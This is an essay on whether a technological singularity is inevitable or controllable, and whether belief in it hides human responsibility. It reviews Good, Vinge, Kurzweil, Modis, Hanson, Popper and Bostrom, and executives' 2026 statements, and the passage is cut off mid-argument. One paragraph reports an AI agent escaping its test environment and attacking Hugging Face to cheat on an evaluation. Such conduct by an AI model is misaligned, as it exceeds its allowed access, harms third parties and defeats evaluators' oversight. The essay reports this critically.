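# Is a technological singularity inevitable, can people control it, and does believing in it hide human responsibility?

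## What "singularity", "inevitable" and "controllable" mean

A technological singularity is a transition to intelligence beyond the human level, after which people can no longer foresee or direct events. In most versions, machines have this new intelligence. For half a century, mostly mathematicians and science-fiction writers discussed the idea. Now the heads of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) companies discuss it too, and in 2026 some of them announced that it had begun.

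People disagree about whether a singularity will happen regardless of what anyone chooses, whether anyone can direct it, and whether anyone is to blame if it goes badly. They often argue that since it is coming, nobody can direct it, and that since nobody can direct it, nobody is to blame. Each of these inferences needs its own support. The questions are easy to confuse, partly because "singularity," "inevitable" and "control" each have several meanings, and a speaker can switch from one meaning to another within a sentence.

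### Von Neumann's remark and Good's argument

John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who helped found game theory and computing, is the first person known to have spoken of a singularity in technology. His remark survives in one sentence of a memorial essay by his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, *John von Neumann, 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was making in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race," after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

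In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point where a function breaks down so badly that its output approaches no value, not even infinity, as the input nears the point. In any neighborhood of the point, however small, the output comes as close as one likes to every number, so nobody can work out a value at the point from the values around it. A single reported sentence is too little to show whether von Neumann meant the term this strictly, and that sentence does not mention intelligent machines. His authority is not much of a guide either. Ulam credited him with amazingly good forecasts of the events leading to the Second World War, but added that the calamity he had thought extremely likely soon after the war never came.

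I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, brought machines into the discussion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Later writers use "superintelligence" for a system that far surpasses the best humans in almost every intellectual task. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion," thought it would "unquestionably" follow, and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make."

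But Good adds a condition in the same sentence: the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." An article on the technology site Gizmodo notes that writers who quote the passage almost always leave out these words and the paper's opening line, where Good wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good's abstract omits the condition too. The condition is strange because the machine is supposed to tell people how to control it, so they would need a docile machine before they knew how to keep one docile.

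This condition reflects a concern in Good's earlier work. In a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) said that an explosion would "clearly occur" once a good enough machine existed. Whether it led to utopia or to human extermination would depend on how the machines handled it, and the important thing was "to give them the aim of serving human beings." Good (1962) wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

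Good's 1965 argument shows less than people often assume. He starts from a machine that already exists and doesn't show that anyone will build one. He also infers what the machine would do from what it could do. He had noticed this gap in 1962, when he remarked that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. The 1965 argument also doesn't address whether each round of improvement makes the next one easier or harder, a question for mathematics and measurement.

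### Three things people call the singularity

Ulam's sentence and Good's paper between them contain three separate ideas.

One meaning of "singularity" is accelerating change, in which technology improves at a rising pace. The inventor Ray Kurzweil plots that improvement and extends the curves to predict human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. A second meaning is Good's intelligence explosion, a process in which machines design better machines at a rising rate. The third is a horizon beyond which prediction fails. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge compared it to the center of a black hole, arguing that we cannot say what minds greater than ours will do once they drive events.

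Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2007 that the common definitions of "singularity" contradict one another. Someone who extends a curve to describe life in 2045 does not believe in a horizon before 2045. Better tools and more researchers could produce acceleration without any machine cleverer than its makers. An intelligence explosion might run for months inside one company while the economy outside went on as before. So evidence for one kind of singularity is not automatically evidence for another. A steep rise in scientific output supports accelerating change, but it supports an intelligence explosion only to the extent that machines are doing the work that makes the next machines better.

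Losing the ability to predict a process is also different from losing the ability to direct it. Someone who hires a grandmaster to play chess for them cannot predict the moves, but can expect to win and can call off the game. Prediction does not guarantee control either, since astronomers can predict eclipses to the second but cannot change them.

### Four strengths of "inevitable"

People who call the singularity likely are making a forecast that already accounts for what people will probably do. For example, a forecaster might put the odds at 90% because no government seems willing to stop it. People who call the singularity inevitable make the stronger claim that it will come whatever people now choose. Many of them rely on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it.

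The mildest inevitability claim is that the singularity will happen eventually. Given enough centuries, somebody will build the machines, and refusing to build them today only delays it. A second claim is that the singularity will happen if it is possible. Someone can believe this and still expect no singularity because they think physics or engineering rules it out. The first claim logically implies the second, so the second adds something only if it is about causes. It then means that possibility is enough by itself to bring the singularity about, without any particular market, war or ambition. A third claim is that the singularity will arrive at about a fixed date. A fourth is that it will arrive in a fixed form, with its owners, the machines' aims and everyone else's fate already determined.

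Suppose two towns face each other across a gorge and trade so heavily that sooner or later they will have a bridge. The trade makes that true. It does not follow that people bridge every gorge they can, and in fact they leave plenty alone. Suppose now that they did, and that feasibility alone were enough to get a bridge built. The year would still depend on how much the two councils cared to borrow. Let an unbreakable treaty settle the year, and the towns can still choose between a toll bridge and a free one. Finally, let the rock permit only one design and the treaty settle the toll. If the deck falls on opening day because the contractor left out half the bolts, nobody at the inquiry will accept that the bridge was coming anyway. The bridge was inevitable; the missing bolts were not. (It is a harder case if any other contractor would have left out the same bolts.)

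People do hold some of these claims without the others. Good was certain that the machine, once built, would lead to an intelligence explosion, but he left the outcome open. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a similar position in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He describes a rite of passage that humanity is about to face, but calls the conviction that doom is inevitable "a false and self-fulfilling belief."

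### What people might control, and what they answer for

"Can people control it?" could refer to three kinds of control. People might control whether and when a singularity happens, by refusing to build the machines or by slowing the work. They might control which form it takes, as in Good's proposal for the United Nations. Form here means who builds the systems, how many there are, what law governs them and who benefits. Or people might control what the systems do once they are running, which was the point of Good's docility condition. Control in this sense means that the machines follow instructions, accept correction and stop when someone tries to stop them.

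Success at one of these does not bring success at the others. Engineers might know how to make machines obey even as governments fail to halt the race between their companies. A treaty might delay the machines by thirty years without anyone learning how to keep them in check. And if a perfectly obedient machine obeys only one firm or one general, the engineers have solved their problem, but everyone else has lost any say over the form a singularity takes.

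This also shows how much control each inevitability claim would rule out if it were true. If a singularity will happen eventually, people can't prevent it permanently, but delaying it and shaping its form remain possible. If its date is fixed, they can't delay it. They lose the remaining control only if its form is fixed and that form includes how the machines behave. Someone who argues that nobody can stop AI and concludes that nobody can govern it is drawing the strongest conclusion from evidence for a weaker one.

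Responsibility also has several meanings. A person is causally responsible for an outcome if something they did helped to bring it about. They are morally to blame if they deserve reproach for it. Blame ordinarily requires that they knew or should have known what they were doing and had a real alternative. They are legally accountable if a court or regulator can make them answer for the outcome, pay damages or suffer a penalty, and sometimes people who did nothing wrong are legally required to pay. In the bridge collapse, the crane driver who lowered the last girder helped to cause the collapse but is not to blame. The manager who saved money on bolts is to blame, and the company may owe damages even if its directors knew nothing. Tracing an outcome to competition or to "the technology" is therefore a claim about causes, and it doesn't settle who is to blame or who is legally accountable.

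### The announcements of 2026

The executives who said in 2026 that the singularity had arrived, or nearly arrived, did not all mean the same thing by it, and they generally claimed less than the word suggests.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference on May 19 by telling the audience that "we're at the foothills of the singularity," a line he and his colleagues had debated beforehand. Interviewed that day by Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he said he takes the word to mean "the era that we're in." He was describing an early stage of accelerating change, not an intelligence explosion. According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Hassabis saw only "soft self-improvement" so far, meaning that AI programs which write code were making human engineers much more productive.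 He still expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across all kinds of mental work, around 2030. He also told Axios that his terms had been "a little bit provocative," and that he chose them to make governments and economists prepare, which suggests he thinks people's actions can still make a difference.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was blunter in an interview that Ti Morse (2026) published as *Sam Altman* on the podcast Relentless on July 25. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said. "This is the moment." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained the term as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself, but that is the reporter's definition and is not in Altman's quoted words. His June 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity," is a better guide to what he meant. *Sam Altman thinks the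 singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarizes the essay as describing a gradual transformation in which improving abilities become routine, whereas Kurzweil's version has an unmistakable break. On that reading, Altman also means accelerating change. That claim is hard to test because, as Quiroz-Gutierrez observes, each new ability can count as one more sign that the transformation has arrived.

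Altman spoke within days of an incident in which an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. In reply to an online post that mentioned the attack, Elon Musk wrote, "We are in the Singularity," without defining the term. Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed. In his view, a singularity would require an AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself, and these models were pursuing a task that people had assigned until OpenAI shut them down. Jackson and Altman could both be right, because Jackson was testing for loss of control and Altman was describing a pace of progress. Altman did not treat the outcome as settled. He called some rival companies' visions of the future "quite terrifying" and promised to make sure that they were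 "not what happens."

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the fullest statement in a lecture at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok on October 17, the text of which appeared in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He defined the singularity as a future in which AI speeds up science and technology as a whole "so quickly that it is hard for humans to keep up," and said that convincing evidence of its beginning had appeared that year. He cited AI's part in solving longstanding mathematical problems, designing viruses and running laboratory equipment. He also cited a nearly tenfold rise in the code that Anthropic's researchers produce compared with the company's first four years. In a later issue of the newsletter, Clark again defined the period by its rate of technological and scientific progress.

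This is accelerating change again, although Clark also used the language of the horizon. He titled the lecture "Inside the Event Horizon" and quoted Vinge on a point where "our models must be discarded." According to *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, Clark also presented a forecast from Anthropic's internal modeling that American output could reach 44 trillion dollars by 2030, up from a little over 30 trillion, if the technology keeps advancing. The two senses are hard to reconcile here, because such a forecast assumes that at least one model still holds.

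In the same report, Clark warns of a singularity in which AI develops faster than humans can control. In the printed lecture, he describes humans struggling to keep up, which is a weaker claim. Clark ad-libbed parts of the speech, so he may have said both. 财联社 also reports him as saying that AI remained under human control for now, that policymakers had only a few years left to build safeguards, and that countries should cooperate on unusually strict rules. In Clark's view, the acceleration has started, but people can still decide what form it takes and how the machines behave. Introducing the text, he described himself as both a narrator of what is happening in AI and an agent behind it, and said that he was trying to be clear about "my own culpability," so he was not offering the acceleration as an excuse.

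## The argument from accelerating growth

The executives who announced the singularity in 2026 were mostly describing how fast things had become. An older argument treats that speed as proof that a singularity is coming. According to this argument, progress has accelerated for as long as anyone can measure it, and a parliament will not stop a trend that continued through the fall of Rome and the Black Death. If that is right, we can know that somebody will build the machines without knowing who or why.

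The American historian Henry Adams reasoned this way before computers existed. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe the "Law of Acceleration" that he drew in 1904 from the doubling of coal extraction and later extended to thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Coal output was then doubling about every ten years. At that pace the world would have mined some four thousand times as much coal in 2020 as in 1900, but it mined roughly ten times as much.

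Adams's 1909 calculation depends on the unit of time he used. He supposed that each phase of history lasts the square root of the one before, so three hundred years of machinery would be followed by about seventeen years of electricity and then four years of a more refined phase. But three hundred years is also about 110,000 days, and the square root of that is 331 days, which would make the electrical phase last less than a year.

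### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Whether a curve ever reaches infinity depends on a small difference in its equation. A quantity x grows exponentially if it adds the same percentage every year:

dx/dt = kx

It then doubles every 0.693/k years for as long as the equation holds. At 2 percent growth a year, the doubling time is about 35 years. The quantity becomes enormous, but it is finite on any given date.

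In hyperbolic growth the percentage itself rises as x gets bigger:

dx/dt = kx^(1+e), where e is a positive number

To find out when x becomes infinite, divide both sides by x^(1+e) and integrate from a starting size x₀. The result is

x^(−e) = x₀^(−e) − ekt

The right-hand side falls steadily with time, and x has to grow to keep the left-hand side equal to it. The right-hand side reaches zero, and x reaches infinity, at

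t* = 1 / (e k x₀^e)

If e equals 1, a quantity that starts at 1 and initially grows by 2 percent a year reaches infinity in 50 years. The first doubling takes 25 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into the 50 years. If e equals 0.1, reaching infinity takes 500 years. The quantity reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive e, but never does if e is 0, so a difference in e too small to detect in rough historical data can determine whether the model predicts a singularity or endless finite growth.

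A hyperbolic growth curve reaches infinity at a finite date. No population or economy can be infinite, so the equation must fail by then, but it does not show whether the cause will be dramatic or mundane.

### Von Foerster's doomsday

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois, and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. Most animals get in one another's way as their numbers grow. People can talk, von Foerster reasoned, and so a larger population can form larger coalitions and win more from nature. Its growth rate should rise with its size. The best fit was

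N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The denominator reaches zero, and the population infinity, at 2026.87, which is Friday, November 13, 2026, give or take five and a half years. Over two millennia the formula missed the estimates by only about 7 percent on average. Von Foerster calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his own day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

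TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not take the infinity literally. He had calculated the exact day of doomsday to persuade people to prevent it. He wanted a mechanism to hold population steady, which he called a "peoplo-stat," and he thought people could build one because they now shaped their own environment.

For the start of 2020, the formula gives about 27 billion people, but the true figure was about 7.8 billion. With 6.87 years left, the calculation is 179 billion divided by 6.87 to the power 0.99, which is 6.74. For New Year's Day 2026, the formula gives 205 billion. A little over eight billion people were alive on the predicted Friday.

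For decades, though, population was ahead of the equation's predictions. Stuart Umpleby, who has collected the literature on the equation, lists follow-ups in *Science* titled "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. *End of the world in 2026?* dates population's escape from this path to around 2000.

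The growth rate was a better test of the formula than the size of the population. Under the formula, the yearly growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years remaining, so population should have been growing by 3 percent a year in 1994. It was growing by about half that, and the rate had been falling since the late 1960s. Population was still above the formula's curve only because the slower growth had not yet erased its earlier lead.

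Fertility fell from about five children per woman in the early 1960s to about 2.3 in 2020. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012) gives governments little of the credit. Only China imposed birth control nationwide, and he thinks rising living standards mainly gave people things they would rather do than have children. Von Foerster's loop ran from people to invention, from invention to food, and from food back to more people, and the last step failed. Von Foerster could not have predicted this from his 24 estimates, because in none of those centuries had most of the world been rich enough to show how wealth affects fertility.

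So a trend that had held for a hundred generations ended because of what hundreds of millions of couples wanted, though hardly any of them were trying to end it. This is evidence against treating a long, close fit as proof that choices don't matter. It is weaker evidence that technology must also slow down, since the link from people to invention did not break. Someone who expects machines to do the inventing can argue that the feedback loop may resume without population growth.

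### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Ray Kurzweil (2001) tried to explain why accelerating growth should continue. He argues that each stage of evolution, in which he includes technology, produces better methods that help produce the next stage, so progress speeds up. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also put more money and effort into it, which raises the growth rate itself. Any one technique follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. Another technique then replaces it, he argues, so overall growth remains exponential.

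Kurzweil's best example is computing. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 machines built over the twentieth century and found that five successive technologies fell on one rising curve: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 census, then relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per thousand dollars doubled every three years before 1950, every two years by the mid-1960s and every year by 2001. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019 but computing to keep advancing.

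Kurzweil derives dates from this. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) expected that by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation. He forecast that by 2045 people would have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes the law as Kurzweil's proof that this is inevitable as well as likely. He wrote in the 2005 book that his first book had presented a future "headed inevitably" toward machines far more intelligent than people.

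His curve is exponential, so it never reaches infinity, and he says that growth rates "remain finite." The year 2045 is when the curve passes a level he considers transformative. The date is not very sensitive to this seemingly arbitrary threshold, a strength of the forecast that critics often miss. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, underestimating the human brain's computing power by a factor of a thousand changes the date by only about ten years.

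Kurzweil does blur the two kinds of growth elsewhere. In his 2005 book, the world makes twenty years' worth of progress, at the rate of 2000, in the fourteen years to 2014, and the same amount again in the next seven. Bess, in *Appendix L*, continues the halving and finds that it soon turns absurd. Fourteen plus seven plus three and a half, and so on, adds up to 28 years, which would put unlimited progress in 2028. But Kurzweil's stated premise is that the rate of progress doubles every decade, which gives successive intervals of about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These intervals keep shrinking, but their sum has no limit, so there is no date at which progress becomes unlimited.

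### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, doubted that history follows one smooth curve. He fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. The best-fitting hyperbola reached infinity in 2004 and missed the data by 10 percent on average, while a combination of three exponentials missed by less than 2 percent. He called these three growth modes hunting, farming and industry, each more than a hundred times faster than the last. The economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it would double every 6.3 years once industry had fully taken over.

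Hanson suggests that growth may not have sped up sooner because a new mode of growth needs an economy of a certain size, density or technical level before it can work. If so, another mode might still follow. Extrapolating from the past jumps in growth, he estimated that the economy could come to double every one to two weeks or so, possibly within a century. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67-million-fold in a year.

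That estimate rests on three jumps, one of which is the step from the growth of animal brains to human hunting. Hanson's preferred model also predicted that the industrial part of the economy would overtake the older part in 2020, when total growth would be about halfway between their two rates, or 5.5 percent a year. But in the decade before the pandemic, the world economy grew by 3 to 4 percent a year.

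Whether past growth followed one accelerating curve or a series of distinct modes matters more to inevitability than to how well the data fit. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, thinks that either continuous acceleration or a new mode could explain the speed of the last two centuries. Continuous acceleration would carry on unless something interfered, but something would have to cause another new mode, and two or three past ones don't guarantee it. David Roodman of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, cautions skeptics that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation. He says this time may be different, but it's impossible to be sure.

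### The chart that always ends now

Kurzweil's most reproduced chart, "Countdown to Singularity," plots major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step is a factor of ten, and the events lie close to a straight line.

One objection is that Kurzweil picked the events himself. He replied with fifteen lists from other sources, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, which together show the same line. This answers the charge that he rigged the list, but it doesn't show that history itself accelerated, because everyone who compiled a list lived in the late twentieth century and knew far more about the recent past. If an editor keeps one event from the last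 ten years, one from the last hundred and one from the last thousand, the events will fall on a straight line whatever the pace of change. The fifteen lists also aren't fully independent. Two come from Modis, who drew his milestones from other people's lists and concluded from them that the rate of change was about to fall.

The journalist Kevin Drum noticed that the line on Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years short of the present. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he extended it to the previous month and found that world-changing inventions should now be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a chart of this type. He said it shows that change accelerated in the past, and that projecting the trend requires redrawing the chart with ordinary calendar time along the bottom.

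Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, argued in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that a chart measuring time backward from the present will always pile events up at the present, so someone drawing it in 1800 would have seen a singularity in 1800. He said an exponential curve on ordinary axes misleads in the same way, because its last stretch looks nearly vertical wherever one stops. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, conceded that an exponential looks the same everywhere but denied that this matters. He argued that only specialists cared when the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, but its later growth from 10 million to 80 million changed the world, although the two stretches look identical on a logarithmic chart. He added that he had never used "singularity" to mean a point of infinity.

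Kurzweil's reply is sound for exponentials, but the growth in the chart may not be exponential. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, took the version of the chart that uses Modis's milestones and estimated the end date from the data. The milestones fit a hyperbola almost perfectly, with the number of great transitions per year equal to 2.054/(2029 − t), where t is the year. For 1829, the formula gives about one transition per century.

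This also limits Kelly's objection. On Korotayev's curve, someone using the same list in 1800 would have found that the gaps stopped shrinking at about a century, and the line would have bent. The line would have stayed straight only if that person had filled in the recent past with smaller events. Kelly is right about the chart to the extent that people who list milestones do this.

Korotayev reads 2029 as an inflection point, after which the pace of change will begin to slow. He doesn't expect an explosion that year. His formula is easy to check before then, because it implies that by the end of 2026 there will be about one transition a year on the scale of the industrial revolution.

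### S-curves and their ceilings

Modis holds that natural growth is never exponential for long. In his model, growth is proportional both to what a process has already achieved and to what remains before it hits a ceiling:

X(t) = M / (1 + exp(−a(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and a sets the steepness. Early on, the curve nearly matches an exponential, and the two differ by 15 percent only when the process reaches 13 percent of its ceiling. American oil production, for instance, fitted an exponential well from 1859 to 1951. Modis infers that the processes on Kurzweil's charts have perhaps a seven- to fourteenfold increase left, which would be far too little for a singularity.

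Kurzweil accepts that every exponential eventually flattens but thinks the limit for computing is so high that the singularity will come first. He also argues that growth continues through a cascade, in which a new S-curve begins as the old one levels off. Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, answers that growth in a cascade slows between one S-curve and the next. In his 2012 chapter, he adds that the small S-curves sit within a larger one that also flattens.

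Nobody can tell from the early part of a growth curve where it will level off, as Modis's own forecasts show. In 2012 he argued that transistor counts would rise less than eightfold before they stopped. The Intel processor due that year had 3.1 billion transistors, and Nvidia's H100 graphics processor of 2022 has 80 billion, about 26 times as many. He thought internet use had already peaked in the United States at 72 percent of the population and would stall at a third of people outside America and Europe, but more than two thirds of the world is now online. For world population, he got a ceiling of around nine billion from the data since 1900 and 1.75 trillion from the data since the time of Christ.

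Modis has also revised his milestones. In an update in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he observed that an exponential trend would have produced new ones in 2008, 2015 and 2018. None had come, and his S-curve put the next at around 2033. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) now counts AI as a milestone, dated 2023, and expects the next around 2050. He measures how much complexity a milestone added by how soon the next one followed, and finds that society is near peak complexity. Yet the most recent gap, 28 years from the internet to AI, is the shortest on his list. By his own measure, complexity was still rising at the last data point, and the decline appears only in his extrapolation.

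Past growth fits both Kurzweil's curve, which keeps rising, and Modis's, which levels off, so neither can establish his forecast from the data alone. Choosing between them requires knowing what drives the growth and what could stop it.

### Popper on trends and laws

The philosopher Karl Popper attacked this way of reasoning in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that a law of nature holds whenever certain conditions are met, while a trend is a fact about one stretch of history and lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. In his view, people who predict history mistake trends for laws because they can't imagine those conditions changing. *Googling the Future* likewise accuses Kurzweil of mistaking phenomena that may be temporary and local for a metaphysical principle, and of devaluing people's power to choose their technologies.

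This objection is decisive against a curve offered without conditions, such as Adams's coal curve or von Foerster's hyperbola. It is weaker against Kurzweil, because Popper did not object to people who state the conditions a trend depends on, and Kurzweil states some. He told Drum that one may extend a trend only after checking that it won't hit a limit, and he studied the physical limits of computing for that reason. But his conditions include people continuing to invest heavily in computers. With that condition included, his law is that computing will keep improving if people keep paying for it, which may well be true but doesn't show that computing will improve whatever people choose.

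Popper also argued that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly affects it. Nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow, or they would have discovered it today. He applied this argument to calculating machines as well as people, since no predictor can work out its own future results in advance.

Popper's argument stops anyone from describing a future discovery in detail, but it doesn't rule out every prediction about discoveries. A drug company can estimate how many new medicines it will find in a decade without knowing what they are. Vinge relied on this difference. Fisher and Severini report that in 1983 he was more certain that the singularity would come than how it would, and called the how "not important." Popper's argument allows Vinge to conjecture that the singularity will come, but not to call it a law. The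 argument also applies to skeptics, because a person who says that no one will ever find a way to build such machines is predicting the future of knowledge too.

### How the dated forecasts have done

As of late 2026, AI systems solve mathematical problems that had gone unsolved for decades and carry out long programming tasks with little help. People still set most of the goals, and Hassabis thinks AI that matches people in all areas is still some years away. The main forecasts are as follows.

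| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Date given | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, 1909 | Progress becomes "a straight line to infinity" | 2025 at the latest | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | By 2000 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988 | Computers powerful enough for human-level AI | Before 2010 | Met on his own estimate of the power needed, but human-level AI did not follow |
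| Vinge, 1993 | Intelligence greater than human | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Moravec, 1998 | Human-level AI | By 2040 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Computers pass the Turing test | By the end of 2029 | Met in short tests, open in long ones |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | Open |

Good's prediction was less wrong than it looks, because he gave it only slightly better than even odds. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, made a more instructive mistake. He estimated that a brain does about ten trillion operations a second. Supercomputers passed that figure well before 2010, but no one knew what program to run on them.

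Kurzweil's prediction looks much better now than most people expected in 2005. He has bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* noted the bet and reported that many neuroscientists and AI researchers found his timeline highly unrealistic. So far his date has held up better than their doubts, since judges who chat with a language model for a few minutes now often take it for a person. The bet remains unsettled because its rules give each judge two hours with each candidate.

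Kurzweil guessed the timing fairly well but was wrong about the method, which is close to what Popper would have predicted. He expected researchers to scan the brain, work out how each of its several hundred regions operates, and copy the principles into software by the mid-2020s. Nobody has done that. Engineers instead trained large networks on enormous quantities of text.

An accurate guess at the date is some evidence that computing power matters as much as Kurzweil said. It is not much evidence for a law of accelerating growth, since forecasters have named dates throughout the century and some were bound to be close. It is also no evidence that the machines would have come whatever people chose, because a forecast can come true when people keep making the same choice. Kurzweil's own theory includes such choices, since it counts rising investment among the forces behind the curve. The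 curve alone does not explain why companies and governments would keep spending, or why none of them could stop without serious harm to itself.

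## The argument from competition and the order of discovery

Rivalry would explain why the spending continues. A company or government that stops while its competitors go on may lose its market or its security, so each one continues whether or not it likes where the work is heading. This argument doesn't depend on a law of growth. It is stronger if nature sets the order in which inventions become possible, because rivals who keep looking will then find much the same things.

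### Vinge on why bans fail

The best-known version comes from Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He allowed that a singularity might be impossible. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued against thinking machines, and a few researchers suspected that the computers of 1992 fell short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. But "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," he wrote, even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. He argued that all advances in automation bring such economic, military or even artistic advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first."

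Vinge was also more confident that a singularity would come because he saw several routes to superhuman intelligence. Besides AI, he thought that large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, that people might become superhuman by linking closely with computers, and that biologists might improve the brain directly. A ban on AI research would leave the other three routes open. People who improve networks and interfaces mostly don't notice that they are working toward a singularity, and few voters would support a law against better networks.

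Vinge thought that people could not prevent a singularity but had some influence over its form. "We are the initiators," he wrote, and compared the singularity to an avalanche, which small things can trigger. He argued that people are free to set the initial conditions and so can make the outcome less harmful, although he admitted that the right nudge may not be obvious.

This argument is in tension with Vinge's belief that the finished machine would not be an advantage to its owner. He wrote that it would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, that nobody could confine it for long, and that it might kill everyone. A government that understood this would have no competitive reason to take the last step. Competition does explain why it would take the earlier steps, since each brings an advantage. If nobody can tell which step is the last (Vinge expected the event to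 surprise even the researchers involved), a government might take it for the same reasons as the others. But then the outcome depends on ignorance as well as rivalry, and research might reduce the ignorance.

### Bostrom's completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, reached a similar conclusion without mentioning rivals. His "technological completion conjecture" holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He argues that a neglected technology becomes easier to develop as instruments and general understanding improve, until a tiny effort is enough or somebody reaches the same capability by another route. If he is right, anyone enforcing a ban has to stop more people over time, because more people become able to break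 it.

Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be consistent with physics but too difficult to ever achieve, however much effort people make. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even while they continue other research. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second. Accepting the conjecture therefore means assuming that such a ban would fail, so nobody can cite it as evidence for that. This is one reason Bostrom presents it as a conjecture, and he suggests that readers who find it plausible might look for exceptions.

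Even if Bostrom's claim is true, it does not establish when people will obtain a capability, whether they will use it, or in what order they will obtain several. States have kept nuclear weapons but have not used one in war since 1945. The distinction between having a capability and using it is less reassuring for superintelligence, because developers find out what a system can do mainly by running it.

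The order of discovery may matter more than Bostrom's wording suggests. He counts institutions as technology, including *Robert's Rules of Order*, the standard American manual for running meetings, so the capabilities people eventually obtain should include a reliable means of detecting and stopping forbidden research. If they obtain that before superintelligence, what happens next depends on whether they decide to use it.

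### Dafoe on how competition selects societies

Vinge asserted that competition defeats restraint. In 2015, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, tried to explain how. Many historians and sociologists of technology had come to think that no serious person believed in technological determinism. When they studied an invention closely, they found people with competing ideas making decisions, and no sign of technology acting by itself.

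Dafoe thinks they looked too closely to see the pattern. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he compared them to scientists who know that wind and thrown rocks make waves. These scientists dismiss a colleague who has noticed that the water is highest when the moon is overhead, because the colleague can't explain how the moon raises it.

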